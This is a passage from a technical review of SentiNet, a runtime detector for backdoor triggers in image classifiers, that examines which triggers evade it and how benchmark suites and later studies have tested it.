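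In the closest published experiment, Lovisotto and colleagues projected light onto a real stop sign, 60 cm across, and filmed it from different distances and angles under five levels of room light. The two traffic-sign classifiers had no backdoors. SentiNet missed between 93% and 100% of the attack frames, with no significant difference between using noise and using a checkerboard.

Lovisotto and colleagues attribute this failure to the size of the affected area. The projection changes much of the sign's surface, and on SentiNet's plot the attacks fell among the clean inputs. Filming alone probably doesn't explain it, because SentiNet caught most of the filmed toaster patches, although that test used different networks and a different method for making masks. Because a Post-it note is much smaller than the projection, the experiment doesn't predict how SentiNet would do on the real stop sign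 that Gu and colleagues photographed with a yellow Post-it note on it. That sign would be a sensible first test.

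## When the assumptions about the trigger fail

SentiNet depends on three assumptions about a trigger. The first is that the trigger is compact, so a program can cut it out. The second is that it overrides almost any class, so it still works on the clean images that SentiNet pastes it onto. The third is that the heatmap highlights it, which *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes as the model always "focusing" on the backdoor feature.

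Chou and colleagues include the first two assumptions in their definition of the attack, which they call "localized" and "universal", so a trigger that violates either one is outside the scope they claimed. The definition doesn't include the assumption about the heatmap. But their attacker knows exactly how SentiNet works and may alter the model before the defender receives it, so a model trained to produce misleading heatmaps is within scope. If such a model defeats the detector, that counts against their claim of robustness.

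### Triggers with no region to cut out

An attacker can spread a trigger over the whole image, for example by blending in a faint pattern, warping the image slightly or changing the entire surface of an object. The masking step then fails, and the image's position on SentiNet's plot depends on what Grad-CAM marks.

If Grad-CAM marks most of the image, the average confidence falls and the point lands on the left among the harmless close-ups, on the benign side of the decision boundary. If Grad-CAM marks a small area, the mask contains only a fragment of the trigger. For a pattern blended over all 1,024 pixels of a 32×32 image, a mask of 200 pixels captures about 20% of it. If that fragment doesn't change the predictions on other images, the point lands at the bottom right with the small benign details, which is also on the benign side of the boundary.

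In the clearest measured case, SentiNet missed Lovisotto and colleagues' projections onto stop signs in 93% to 100% of attack frames. They had already replaced Grad-CAM with the finer XRAI, so a coarse heatmap can't explain the failure. A sharper outline helps little when the altered area covers most of the sign.

The experiment may also break the second assumption, because Lovisotto and colleagues designed the projection for a stop sign and didn't require it to work on other signs. A projection that worked on many kinds of sign would test the effect of size more cleanly. The sample size is also unclear. They describe 100 attack frames per setting but report some rates, such as 93.43%, that can't come from 100 frames.

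Lovisotto and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which retrains the classifier on deliberately disturbed images. In the dimmest light, it cut the attack's success from 99.96% to 20% of frames on one network and from 100% to 0.06% on the other. These figures may overstate its advantage over SentiNet, because the projections in the videos had been optimized against the original networks. When they retrained the first network in the ordinary way, the same projections never fooled it. The improvement may therefore come largely from the new weights, and an attacker could optimize a new projection against those.

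*WaNet* (2021) shows that human inspection is a weak backup for catching warped images that a detector misses. The study told 40 people about the attack, then showed them a mix of 25 traffic-sign photographs and 25 warped copies and asked which were genuine. They were wrong 28% of the time, four times the highest rate for earlier kinds of trigger. On the warped copies alone they were wrong 38.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

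*Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) compares Grad-CAM heatmaps from four layers of a ResNet-18. It finds similar patterns for clean images and for images with a very subtle trigger, and attributes the similarity to that subtlety. If the heatmaps are nearly the same, SentiNet will cut out much the same region with or without the attack, and choosing an earlier layer is unlikely to fix this.

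### Triggers that work on only some classes

A compact trigger can still escape if it works on few of the clean images. Write $w_c$ for the share of the clean set that belongs to class $c$, and $s_c$ for the probability that the pasted region makes the model assign an image of class $c$ to $y$, the class predicted for the input. The expected fooled rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[F] = \sum_c w_c\, s_c.$$

The share of clean images that a pasted trigger fools is an average of its success rates on each class, weighted by how common the class is in the clean set. A universal trigger succeeds on every class, so the weights hardly matter. With a source-specific trigger, the classes on which it fails lower the average.

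Suppose the clean set has 100 images split equally among ten classes, not counting the target class. If a trigger works on every image of one class and on no others, the expected fooled rate is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. SentiNet will count about 10 fooled images, instead of the 100 it would count for a trigger that works on every class. Both triggers are equally dangerous on the source class.

Real source-specific triggers don't separate the source class perfectly from the others. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured such triggers on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Depending on the settings, the triggers worked on 96% to 98% of images in the source class and on 4.7% to 12.1% of images in other classes. The table applies the formula to two of their settings and to some idealized triggers. It assumes equal numbers of clean images per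 class and leaves out the target class.

| Trigger | Source class's share of the clean set | Success on source class | Success elsewhere | Expected fooled rate | Result in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | any | 95% | 95% | 0.95 | flagged |
| One class in ten, no other successes | 10% | 100% | 0% | 0.10 | accepted |
| Traffic signs, more successes elsewhere | 2.4% | 97% | 12.1% | 0.14 | flagged |
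| Traffic signs, fewer successes elsewhere | 2.4% | 98% | 4.7% | 0.07 | accepted |
| One class in 1,000, no other successes | 0.1% | 100% | 0% | 0.001 | accepted |
| Sample-specific | none | – | 0% | 0 | accepted |

The last column uses the parabola fitted earlier, with a tolerance of 0.03 and an average confidence of 0.91. At that confidence, the curve's height is 0.07. The trigger that works on one class in ten lies above the curve, but its distance from it is only 0.02, which is within the tolerance, so SentiNet accepts it. On the plot, the source-specific triggers are all near the bottom right, while the universal trigger is at the top right.

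In the fourth row, the source class contributes only 0.023 to the fooled rate. The other 0.046 comes from classes on which the trigger wasn't supposed to work, so SentiNet's evidence of such a trigger comes mostly from unintended successes.

If the defender draws the clean images at random, the set can also miss the source class by chance. With 42 equally common classes besides the target, a set of 100 images has about a 9% chance of containing none from the source class. With 1,000 classes, the chance is about 90%. Because SentiNet uses the same clean set for every input, the source class would stay missing until the defender changed the set. Drawing the same number of images from each class solves the problem for 42 classes, but for 1,000 classes it requires at least 1,000 images.

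A backdoor learned from images of one class may not be source-specific. When Tang and colleagues poisoned a traffic-sign model in the ordinary way, using 200 altered images from a single class, the trigger worked on 54.6% of images across all classes. With 200 altered images from each of ten classes, it worked on 95.8%. The flower on the stop signs may therefore work on many other signs, though Tang and colleagues tested a different trigger on a different network. Even a fooled rate of 0.55 would be far above the boundary if the average confidence were high.

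### SentiNet's scores on source-specific triggers

Tang and colleagues tested SentiNet on 2,000 clean images and 2,000 images with triggers. They fixed the true positive rate and reported how many clean images the detector would flag at that rate.

| Dataset | True positive rate | False positive rate, ordinary trigger | False positive rate, source-specific trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 95% | 0.08% | 82.6% |
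| Traffic signs | 99% | 0.09% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 0% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 0.05% | 93.3% |

Flagging 95% of all images at random would catch 95% of attacks and wrongly flag 95% of clean images. SentiNet's false positive rate of 82.6% is only slightly better. Source-specific attacks and clean images overlap heavily, and on the published plot the attacks lie at the bottom right among the clean images. The results don't show how many of these attacks SentiNet would catch at a false positive rate of 5%, which is closer to how an operator would use it.

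In the traffic-sign test, Tang and colleagues gave SentiNet the exact trigger instead of having Grad-CAM find it, and for clean images they used the centre of the picture, where the sign usually is. Poor masks therefore can't explain the failure. They argue that an ordinary trigger largely determines the model's internal representation of an image, whereas the effect of a source-specific trigger also depends on the rest of the picture.

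A real mask may include part of the original object as well as the trigger, which the test does not account for. If the trigger needs features of a stop sign, a large piece of the sign pasted along with it could supply them, and the fooled rate might rise. But the larger region would lower the average confidence and move the point to the left, towards the benign close-ups. SentiNet's subtraction step is meant to remove the piece of sign, which would leave a trigger that works on few other images.

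A defender could instead calculate a separate fooled rate for each class and look at the highest. In the example with ten classes, the source class would have a rate of 1 even though the average is 0.1. This method needs enough images in every class. If 100 images are spread over 42 classes, each class has only two or three. Using 20 per class would require 840 images and more than eight times as many classifier runs.

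Similar classes would cause false alarms. Pasting a piece of a 50 km/h sign onto 30 km/h signs might make the model classify most of them as 50 km/h, even without a backdoor. The defender would have to refit the decision boundary using the highest class rate for the clean inputs too, and the new boundary might be too high to detect many triggers.

Tang and colleagues tried a related change on STRIP, which blends images, by giving it clean images from the source class only. A real defender would have to know that class to do this. At a true positive rate of 95%, the false positive rate fell from 75.4% to 54.2% on traffic signs and from 21.6% to 11.3% on CIFAR-10. SentiNet might improve more because pasting leaves the rest of the clean image intact, but the traffic sign result is not encouraging.

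### Triggers made for a single image

Even separate counts for each class don't help against a sample-specific trigger. The attacker generates the pattern for one image, but SentiNet pastes it onto different ones, so every $s_c$ and the fooled rate are close to zero whichever clean images the defender chooses.

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) concludes that its attack bypasses SentiNet because Grad-CAM misses the trigger and produces very different heatmaps for different attacked images. The conclusion is probably right, but part of the argument wrongly assumes that SentiNet compares heatmaps from different images. SentiNet tests each input separately, so differences between heatmaps wouldn't protect a trigger that worked on every image. Grad-CAM's failure to find the trigger matters more. The formula also implies that even a perfectly cut-out trigger of this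 kind should have little effect on another image.

Chou and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks may be difficult for SentiNet, including patches that work only with specific images, and say that their impact needs further study.

### Heatmaps that miss the trigger

Even a compact, universal trigger can escape detection if SentiNet never tests it. Suppose a small square in the corner makes a model classify a photo of a dog as "automobile", but the heatmap for "automobile" marks the dog's head. SentiNet then pastes the head onto clean images. The model classifies hardly any of them as "automobile", so the point lands at the bottom right of the plot.

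Chou and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily hide the trigger region from the heatmap. The heatmap shows which regions strongly influence the prediction, and the attack needs the trigger to have that influence, so they expect hiding it to weaken the attack.

SentiNet first tested whether an attacker could move the heat in the heatmap away from the trigger. Noise over the whole image could produce almost any heatmap, but an attacker who controls only a small region can't add such noise. With the noise confined to one region, the heat stayed near that region.

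The researchers then tried to make patches that both fooled the classifier and stayed out of the heatmap, varying the balance between the two aims. At each setting, they made 40 patches and put each on 100 ImageNet photographs. The more often the patches escaped the heatmap, the less often they fooled the classifier. At the best setting, the patches did both on about 10% of images.

Chou and colleagues counted a patch as hidden if its overlap with the marked region was below 0.5, but they didn't put these images through the rest of the detector, so the 10% doesn't measure how often attacks would get past SentiNet. A patch with an overlap of 0.4 might still produce a cut-out that fools the model on many clean images, and one with an overlap of 0.6 might not. The figure is also an average over 40 patches, and an attacker would use the best of them. Chou and colleagues describe the variation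 between patches as slight, so this may not change much.

The evidence on class proposal is weaker because it consists of reasonable arguments rather than test results. Chou and colleagues examined how selective search works and concluded that someone controlling a small region probably couldn't dictate the segments elsewhere in the image. They considered another attack on this step very hard, if not infeasible, and invited other researchers to investigate.

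### Attackers who control the training

All 40 patches at each setting targeted a VGG-16 that had not been tampered with. The attacker could change pixels but not the network's weights. The experiment therefore supports a claim about adversarial patches on untampered models.

A backdoor attacker may also choose the model's weights. Grad-CAM summarizes the gradients at one layer, and two models can make nearly the same predictions while producing different heatmaps. Grad-CAM can therefore mark a region other than the one that determines the prediction. The trade-off that Chou and colleagues measured might not hold for an attacker who can train the model.

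*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) showed that SentiNet can fail when a backdoored model is trained to give misleading explanations. On such models, a classifier using SentiNet's two measures distinguished attacks from clean inputs with at most 66.4% accuracy, compared with at least 97% on ordinary backdoors.

The backdoor in these models was otherwise the kind SentiNet is supposed to catch. The trigger was a 4×4 square that covered 1.6% of each 32×32 CIFAR-10 image, and it worked on nearly 100% of images from other classes. Accuracy on clean images was about 91%, compared with 91.9% before the attack, so a buyer would learn little from ordinary tests.

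A later version, *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* by Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, gives slightly different figures. At SentiNet's usual threshold of 15%, the overlap between mask and trigger was 0.71 for the ordinary backdoor and below 0.01 for the misleading models. Raising the threshold in steps to 55% didn't recover the trigger. Accuracy was at most 65% on the misleading models and at least 99.4% on the ordinary one.

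Random guessing would give 50%, so the measures still contained some information. On equal numbers of attacks and clean inputs, a detector would be 65% accurate if it caught 35% of attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of clean inputs, or if it caught 65% and wrongly flagged 35%. The accuracy alone doesn't show which is closer to the actual result. All the published accuracies are multiples of 1/160, which suggests 160 test points. In that case, the 95% interval for the 65% figure is about 57% to 72%.

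Noppel and colleagues got these accuracies from a support vector machine trained on labelled examples of both clean inputs and attacks. SentiNet's defender has no such examples, so the accuracies are probably higher than SentiNet would achieve.

*Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) studies backdoors in learned patterns that adapt a trained model to a new task. It reports that SentiNet does much worse on optimized triggers than on fixed ones, and calls the detector "consistently ineffective" on the optimized triggers because Grad-CAM can't locate them accurately.

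### Finer heatmaps and combined explanations

Chou and colleagues proposed two extensions for attacks beyond SentiNet's scope. For triggers made of separate pieces, they suggested finer visualization methods such as Grad-CAM++. For triggers that aren't universal, they suggested using the outputs of the model's neurons to detect anomalies, instead of relying only on whether the trigger works on other images.

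A finer heatmap doesn't help when the trigger covers the whole object, as the XRAI masks on the lit stop signs show. It also doesn't help if it still marks the dog's head instead of the square in the corner.

Using several explanation methods is more promising against models trained to produce misleading explanations. Noppel and colleagues found that training a model to mislead one method doesn't reliably mislead another, although the effect carried over somewhat between Grad-CAM and a method that passes relevance back through the network. A defender could therefore make masks with two or three methods and test all of them. This takes more computation, and the extra masks require a new calibration.

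The protection is limited because Noppel and colleagues also produced models that misled three methods at once. They argue that an attacker can't know which method the defender will use and that covering every possibility would probably take too many resources. This gives the defender a reason to keep the choice secret. Relying on that secrecy provides weaker security than Chou and colleagues claimed, since they assumed that the attacker knows everything about the detector.

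Adding noise to the input doesn't solve the problem, because the noise can make the classifier useless long before it disables the trigger. In a test by Noppel and colleagues on a related attack, accuracy on clean images began to fall when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, but the attack success rate held until 2.5.

### Covering the region in the original image

Chou and colleagues also suggested filling the suspect region of the original image with the inert pattern and reporting the model's new prediction, so that the system could keep running after an alarm. This could also help against source-specific and sample-specific triggers, because it doesn't require the trigger to work on any other image.

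Flagging an image whenever covering its salient region changes the prediction would raise many false alarms, because covering the dog in an ordinary photograph also changes the prediction. With nothing to show which prediction was correct, the system would have to either use the new one or pass both to a person.

Februus, a later defence based on SentiNet, removes the region that the heatmap marks and fills the gap with generated image content. In tests by Noppel and colleagues, it cut the attack success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 6.3%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 92.5% to 85.6%. On the models that produce misleading heatmaps, the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time. Because Februus repairs the original image, it doesn't require a universal trigger, but the trigger must still be compact and the heatmap must still mark it.

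### Looking inside the model

The proposal to use neuron outputs has better support, although the evidence comes from a different detector. Tang and colleagues built one called SCAn, which examines the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. They model this list, $r$, as

$$r = \mu + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is the centre of the image's class and $\varepsilon$ is variation from such things as lighting and pose. In an ordinary class, the images scatter around one centre. The target class of a backdoor contains two groups, the images that really belong there and those that the trigger has moved there, so it should have two centres. SCAn tests whether two centres fit each class much better than one.

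The method Tang and colleagues tested needs no heatmap and doesn't require the trigger to work on every class. They applied it to source-specific triggers, checking one image at a time. When it caught 95% of the attack images, it wrongly flagged 0.32% of clean images on traffic signs and 0.47% on CIFAR-10. At the same detection rate, SentiNet wrongly flagged 82.6% and 85.9%.

Tang and colleagues used 1,000 clean images for SCAn and estimated that it needs about 50 attack images before it can reliably detect more. The first attacks may therefore succeed, which is unacceptable if a single wrong answer could cause a crash. SCAn also relies on the assumption that lighting, pose and similar variation affect all classes in much the same way. This is plausible for faces and traffic signs but less so for a collection that mixes dogs, buildings and food.

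SentiNet can flag a universal trigger the first time it appears, while SCAn can find a source-specific trigger after it has appeared many times. A defender worried about both kinds of trigger could use SentiNet to check each image on arrival and SCAn to look for a second group forming in any class.

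## How benchmark suites and later studies tested it

A benchmark suite runs many attacks and defences under the same conditions, so its scores are easier to compare than those in separate papers. *BackdoorBench* includes code for SentiNet but omits it from its main published comparison. Most independent evidence about SentiNet comes from papers that used it as a baseline while studying another attack or defence, and several of those papers changed part of the method.

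### Implemented but not scored

SCLBD's repository offers three detectors that check images while a model is in use: SentiNet; STRIP, which blends images; and TeCo, which checks how consistently a prediction survives different kinds of image corruption. In a July 2024 paper, SCLBD lists SentiNet's inputs as a backdoored model and a set of clean images. The "backdoored model" is the model that needs protection, whether or not it has a backdoor.

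The main comparison contains 11,492 results, covering 12 attacks and 16 defences on four datasets, with four networks and five poisoning ratios (the share of training images that the attacker alters). SCLBD's discussion of these results names 15 defences and a baseline with no defence, but not SentiNet. SCLBD had already reported the same total in January 2024, in a version of the paper that doesn't list SentiNet among the implemented methods. Both facts suggest that the comparison left SentiNet out, so a SentiNet score attributed to BackdoorBench needs a separate source, such as a later leaderboard entry or the writer's own run of the code.

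The comparison also uses measures that suit a different kind of defence. Most of the 16 methods produce a repaired model, and SCLBD then tests that model's accuracy on clean images and the attack success rate. One summary measure, the defence effectiveness rate, combines the two:

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{A}) - \max(0, \Delta_{C}) + 1}{2},$$

where $\Delta_A$ is the drop in attack success rate and $\Delta_C$ is the drop in clean accuracy. SentiNet leaves the model unchanged. If an evaluator retests the model after running SentiNet, both drops are zero and the DER is 0.5, whether SentiNet flagged every attack or none.

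A fairer calculation treats each flagged image as blocked. An attack then succeeds only if it fools the model and SentiNet doesn't flag it, and a clean image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly and SentiNet doesn't flag it. The table applies this calculation to two of the original experiments, assuming a clean accuracy of 90% and false alarms that are equally likely on correctly and incorrectly classified images.

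| Experiment | Attack success before | Attack success after | Drop in clean accuracy | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, random noise | 92.0% | 0.75% | 0.2 points | 0.96 |
| Road signs | 92.4% | 13.8% | 11.8 points | 0.83 |

The detector rejects about one clean road sign in eight, yet still gets a fairly good DER of 0.83. DER gives a point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of attack success, which penalizes false alarms too little if only a few images in every 10,000 carry a trigger.

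SCLBD's other summary measure, the robust improvement rate, is unsuitable for SentiNet. It has the same form as the DER, but uses the rise in robust accuracy (the share of trigger-bearing images classified correctly) instead of the drop in attack success. Blocking an image doesn't give it the correct class, so even a perfect detector can't score above 0.5 unless a repair step is added, such as covering the suspect region and classifying the image again, as Chou and colleagues suggested.

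For SentiNet, the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate is much easier to interpret than either summary measure.

### Which of the suite's attacks are in scope

An average over all the attacks in BackdoorBench would also be misleading. SCLBD classifies 13 of its 20 attacks as "global", meaning that the trigger affects the whole image, and only seven as "local". Three of the seven don't fit SentiNet's assumptions either:

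- Input-aware generates a different trigger for each image.
- TaCT is the source-specific attack from Tang and colleagues.
- BELT trains the model to ignore incomplete triggers.

The remaining four attacks are reasonably close to those Chou and colleagues set out to detect: BadNets, the trojaning attack from Liu and colleagues, the attack from *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, and a "label-consistent" attack, in which the altered training images keep their correct labels.

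Suppose a detector catches 95% of the images from these four attacks and 5% from each of the other 16. Its average is 23%, which suggests that it hardly works. The same detector could average 80% or more on a suite made up mostly of small-sticker attacks. Results for SentiNet therefore need a separate row for each attack.

Such a test is fairly practical because SCLBD offers backdoored models and matching test images with triggers for download. A builder could start with BadNets on the largest available images and add the other three attacks later. The repository's licence allows only non-commercial use, so a company that wants to put SentiNet into a product would need to get permission to use SCLBD's version or write its own code.

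SCLBD also trained BadNets models with the trigger in the middle or in one corner of the image, then tested them with the trigger elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, a model trained with the trigger in the top left corner also responded to it in the top right, but not in either bottom corner. This pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. A SentiNet implementation that accidentally moves the suspect region when pasting it might therefore appear to work on one dataset and fail on another. A defender can check for this by stamping a known trigger on an image and confirming that the pasted copy has the same coordinates.

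### Reimplementations and other suites

The workshop version of *SentiNet* provided an anonymous copy of the code for reviewers and said that the code and datasets would be published on GitHub after peer review. However, later researchers have used other versions. Lovisotto and colleagues wrote their own, and Qiu and colleagues cite the SentiNet file in Backdoor Toolbox, another public collection.

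These versions can differ in ways that change the scores. Before relying on one, a builder should check:

- whether it proposes other classes and subtracts their masks;
- which layer supplies the heatmap, and how the program enlarges it;
- what threshold turns the heatmap into a mask;
- what fills the region in the control test;
- how it fits the decision boundary and sets the tolerance.

Omitting the subtraction raised the number of missed attacks on Chou and colleagues' face network from 3 to 45.

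Qiu and colleagues changed the boundary by keeping the two clean points with the highest fooled rates in each interval of average confidence, whereas the published algorithm keeps one. If these points have fooled rates of 0.08 and 0.03, the original method fits the curve to 0.08, while the modified one pulls it towards their mean of 0.055. The modified curve depends less on a single unusual photograph, but it is also lower, so it will flag more clean images unless the tolerance is larger.

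SentiNet could also be used to remove poisoned images from a training set. Backdoor Toolbox keeps its SentiNet file in a folder of tools for this purpose, called "cleansers", and Qiu and colleagues describe SentiNet as an option for someone who trains a model on data from an untrusted supplier. The defender would train the model, run SentiNet on the training images, remove the flagged ones and train again.

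SentiNet tests each image the same way whether it is screening inputs to a live system or cleaning a training set, but mistakes have different consequences. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If 1% are poisoned, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% removes 450 of the 500 poisoned images and 2,475 clean ones. Losing those clean images probably does little harm to training, whereas 2,475 false alarms on a live system would be a serious nuisance. The 50 remaining poisoned images are a bigger concern, because they make up about 0.1% of the training set, the lowest poisoning ratio in SCLBD's comparison, and some attacks may still work at that level. A good score as a live detector therefore doesn't establish that SentiNet can clean a training set, or vice versa.

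BackdoorMBTI, a benchmark suite that covers images, text and audio, does not include SentiNet. Of the nine methods listed under *Defenses*, only STRIP checks inputs by perturbing them. SentiNet may have been left out because it works only on images, although three of the nine methods have the same limitation.

These suites change quickly, so a claim that one includes or omits SentiNet should give the version or date. Mercier, Smolin and colleagues (2023), who developed a suite called Backdoor Pony, counted 9 defences in BackdoorBench, 10 in Backdoor Toolbox, 14 in TrojanZoo and 7 in BackdoorBox. By July 2024, BackdoorBench had 32.

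### Results on ordinary triggers

Qiu and colleagues tested SentiNet on BadNets models before and after modifying the attack. Their ordinary trigger was a 6×6 block of random pixels. They poisoned 1% of the training images, and the attack success rate was between 99% and 100% on all three datasets (CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet).

For the ordinary trigger, the attacks and the clean images formed separate groups on SentiNet's plot, and the fitted boundary ran between them. For the modified attack, the groups overlapped and SentiNet could no longer tell them apart. Qiu and colleagues' result confirms that another group's code can reproduce the basic pattern. But they show it only in plots, without naming the dataset or giving true or false positive rates, so there is no detection rate to compare with the original ones.

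Tang et al. and Noppel et al. report results on ordinary triggers, for comparison with the triggers they mainly studied. The table shows how each group handled SentiNet's two main steps.

| Study | Images | How SentiNet got the region | How it separated attacks from clean images | Result on ordinary triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | German traffic signs | Received the exact trigger | Fixed the true positive rate at 95% | False positive rate of 0.08% |
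| Tang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Ordinary trigger test | Fixed the true positive rate at 95% | False positive rate of 0% |
| Noppel and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Grad-CAM | Classifier trained on labelled attacks and clean images | At least 99.4% accuracy |
| Qiu and colleagues | Not named for this test | Grad-CAM | Curve through two high points per interval | Clear separation, no rates |

All three groups found that SentiNet works well on an ordinary small trigger, which is good evidence for the overlay test but weaker evidence for the complete detector. Tang and colleagues skipped the search for the trigger on traffic signs, Noppel and colleagues replaced the decision boundary, and Qiu and colleagues, who came closest to the full procedure, reported no rates, so none of these results measures how often the published method, used as designed, would catch an attack or raise a false alarm.

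Tang and colleagues' traffic-sign result helps explain why SentiNet did worst on road signs in the original evaluation. SentiNet did far better in the later test, where it was given the exact trigger. This suggests that poor masks caused much of the original problem, as Chou and colleagues suspected. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two tests also used different networks, triggers and collections of signs. Repeating the original test with the flower's true outline as the mask would show whether the masks were at fault. If the detection rate rose to nearly 100%, developers would know to improve the heatmap rather than the decision boundary.

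The same substitution helps diagnose problems in any new implementation. The builder stamps a known trigger on some test images and runs SentiNet twice, once with the trigger's true outline and once with the mask from Grad-CAM. If both runs fail, the trigger may not carry over to other images, or the pasting code may be wrong. If only the Grad-CAM run fails, the mask is the problem.

### A published table of capabilities

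*BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) presented a backdoor detector at NDSS, a computer security conference. The paper includes a table comparing the capabilities of 12 detection methods, one of which is SentiNet. The table summarizes what each method supports and does not report test results. Most of the SentiNet entries are right, but some are easy to misread.

| Capability | Entry for SentiNet | Agreement with the SentiNet paper and later tests |
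|---|---|---|
| Works without clean data | No | Correct, because it needs a clean set |
| Works without poisoned data | No | Misleading, because it needs no known attacks for calibration |
| Works without anything from the attacker | No | Misleading for the same reason |
| Detects source-agnostic triggers, which work on any class | Yes | Correct for small triggers |
| Detects source-specific triggers | No | Agrees with Tang and colleagues' results |
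| Detects sample-agnostic triggers, which are the same on every image | Yes | Correct for small triggers |
| Detects sample-specific triggers | No | Agrees with SentiNet's stated scope |
| Detects adaptive attacks | No information | Refers to a type of attack that doesn't target SentiNet |

The entry for poisoned data looks odd because SentiNet fits its boundary to clean inputs only, so a defender doesn't need to collect examples of attacks before using it. Zhang and colleagues probably count the suspicious input itself as data from the attacker, which would make the entry defensible. All seven methods in the table that examine individual images have the same two entries, while Zhang and colleagues' own method examines a model before anyone uses it.

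The table also uses "adaptive" narrowly, for attacks that disguise the difference between clean and poisoned images in the network's internal representations. SentiNet doesn't measure those representations, so it is reasonable that the table has no information about these attacks. But researchers, including Chou and colleagues in the original paper, have tested attackers who try to evade SentiNet in other ways.

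The table's most important omission is the size of the trigger. BackdoorBench includes an attack called Blended, which mixes a faint picture into the whole image. This trigger is the same on every image and works on any class, so a reader relying on the two "yes" entries would expect SentiNet to detect it. SentiNet probably wouldn't, because there is no small region to cut out. An accurate table would have a column for triggers that cover the whole image, with "no" for SentiNet.

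### What small images do to the method

Many published tests of backdoor defences use very small images. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 in *SoK*. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, the full 1,000-class collection of photographs.

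Abad and colleagues tested 16 defences themselves, but SentiNet wasn't one of them. Their review covers papers from nine leading conferences, and SentiNet appeared at a workshop. They made exceptions for STRIP and one other method because so many papers use those two as baselines.

Their experiments show that results on small images can be misleading. Some defences stopped most attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-100 while keeping the model accurate. On ImageNet-1K, only one method kept accuracy between roughly 66% and 80% and held the attack success rate to about 1% or less. The others either let attacks through or ruined the model's accuracy. SCLBD found a milder version of this problem, with most defences scoring clearly lower on Tiny ImageNet than on its three other datasets.

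Small images have a more mixed effect on SentiNet, because they make it much harder to isolate the trigger. PreAct-ResNet18, the network SCLBD uses for most of its examples, reduces a 32×32 image to a 4×4 grid before the final layers, so each cell corresponds to 8×8 pixels. If the mask consists of whole cells and covers a 3×3 trigger, the trigger makes up at most 14% of the suspect region.

A trigger that covers the same share of a 224×224 photograph is 21×21 pixels. VGG-16's 14×14 grid divides the photograph into cells 16 pixels wide. In 56% of possible alignments, the trigger touches only four cells and fills 43% of their area. In the worst case, it touches nine cells and fills 19%. Grad-CAM can therefore cut out this trigger much more cleanly.

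SentiNet is useless with some combinations of network and image size. The standard VGG design halves an image's width and height five times, so a 32×32 image becomes a single cell after the final pooling layer. If Grad-CAM computes its heatmap from that layer, as it did in Chou and colleagues' work on larger images, it can only mark the whole image or none of it.

When the mask covers the whole picture, SentiNet pastes the entire input over every clean image. All 100 test images become identical to the input, so the fooled rate is 1. The inert pattern also covers each clean image entirely, so if the pattern doesn't change, the average confidence is the same for every input. Attacks and clean images then land on the same point of the plot, and no boundary can separate them. Subtracting another class's mask doesn't help, because it removes the mask's only cell.

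Moving back to the last convolutional layer gives a 2×2 grid, in which the smallest region is a quarter of the image. This is finer than a single cell but still far too coarse for a small trigger. Both BackdoorBench and Qiu and colleagues use VGG networks on 32×32 images, so anyone who runs SentiNet on such a model should check the size of the heatmap before looking at any scores. If the grid is this small, SentiNet needs an earlier layer or a method such as XRAI.

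Small-image datasets can also make detection easier. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a balanced clean set of 100 images gives the defender ten examples of each. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a set of that size leaves out at least 900 of them. Large photographs also contain more varied scenes and objects, which may produce more unusual clean points. A poor result on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from a coarse heatmap that would improve on larger images, but a low false positive rate may also rise on them.

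The type of network can matter as much as the size of the image. In Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, one defence cut the attack success rate to about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% on a vision transformer. SentiNet may also work less well on transformers because Grad-CAM was designed for the feature maps of a convolutional network. A program can arrange a transformer's internal values into a grid of image squares and apply the same formula, but this new way of making masks needs its own test.

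The original evaluation of SentiNet holds up well by some of the survey's other standards. Abad and colleagues found that most defences are tested on three datasets and between one and five attacks, which is about what Chou and colleagues used. Chou and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the defence, as only about 58% of the surveyed papers did. Most papers don't discuss what happens when a defence protects a model that has no backdoor. SentiNet's ImageNet test used an untampered network, so its false positive rate of 4.8% gives a rough idea of how often it would raise false alarms on a model without a backdoor.

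## Running SentiNet on live inputs

In live use, SentiNet has to test every image as it arrives, and nearly all of those images will be harmless. Its speed and false positive rate therefore matter at least as much as the share of attacks it catches.

### Time per image

Chou and colleagues timed SentiNet on a VGG-16 network. Everything except selective search ran on a Tesla K80 graphics card.

| Step | Measured time | Time used in the published total |
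|---|---|---|
| Selective search | 2 s | 2 s |
| Grad-CAM | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Classifying the pasted images | 2.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Total | 4.9 s | 2.5 s |

The published total of 2.5 seconds is partly an estimate. Chou and colleagues attributed the slow classification step to their software and replaced its time with 0.1 seconds, the upper end of the 0.04 to 0.1 seconds they expected from a plain run of the network.

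That forecast is probably too low. It cites jcjohnson's *cnn-benchmarks*, a public collection of timings, in which VGG-16 takes 41 to 112 milliseconds with an optimized library. Those times are for batches of 16 images, and SentiNet has to classify hundreds. With $S$ segments, $k$ proposed classes and $N$ clean images, it runs the classifier

$$1 + S + 2N(k+1)$$

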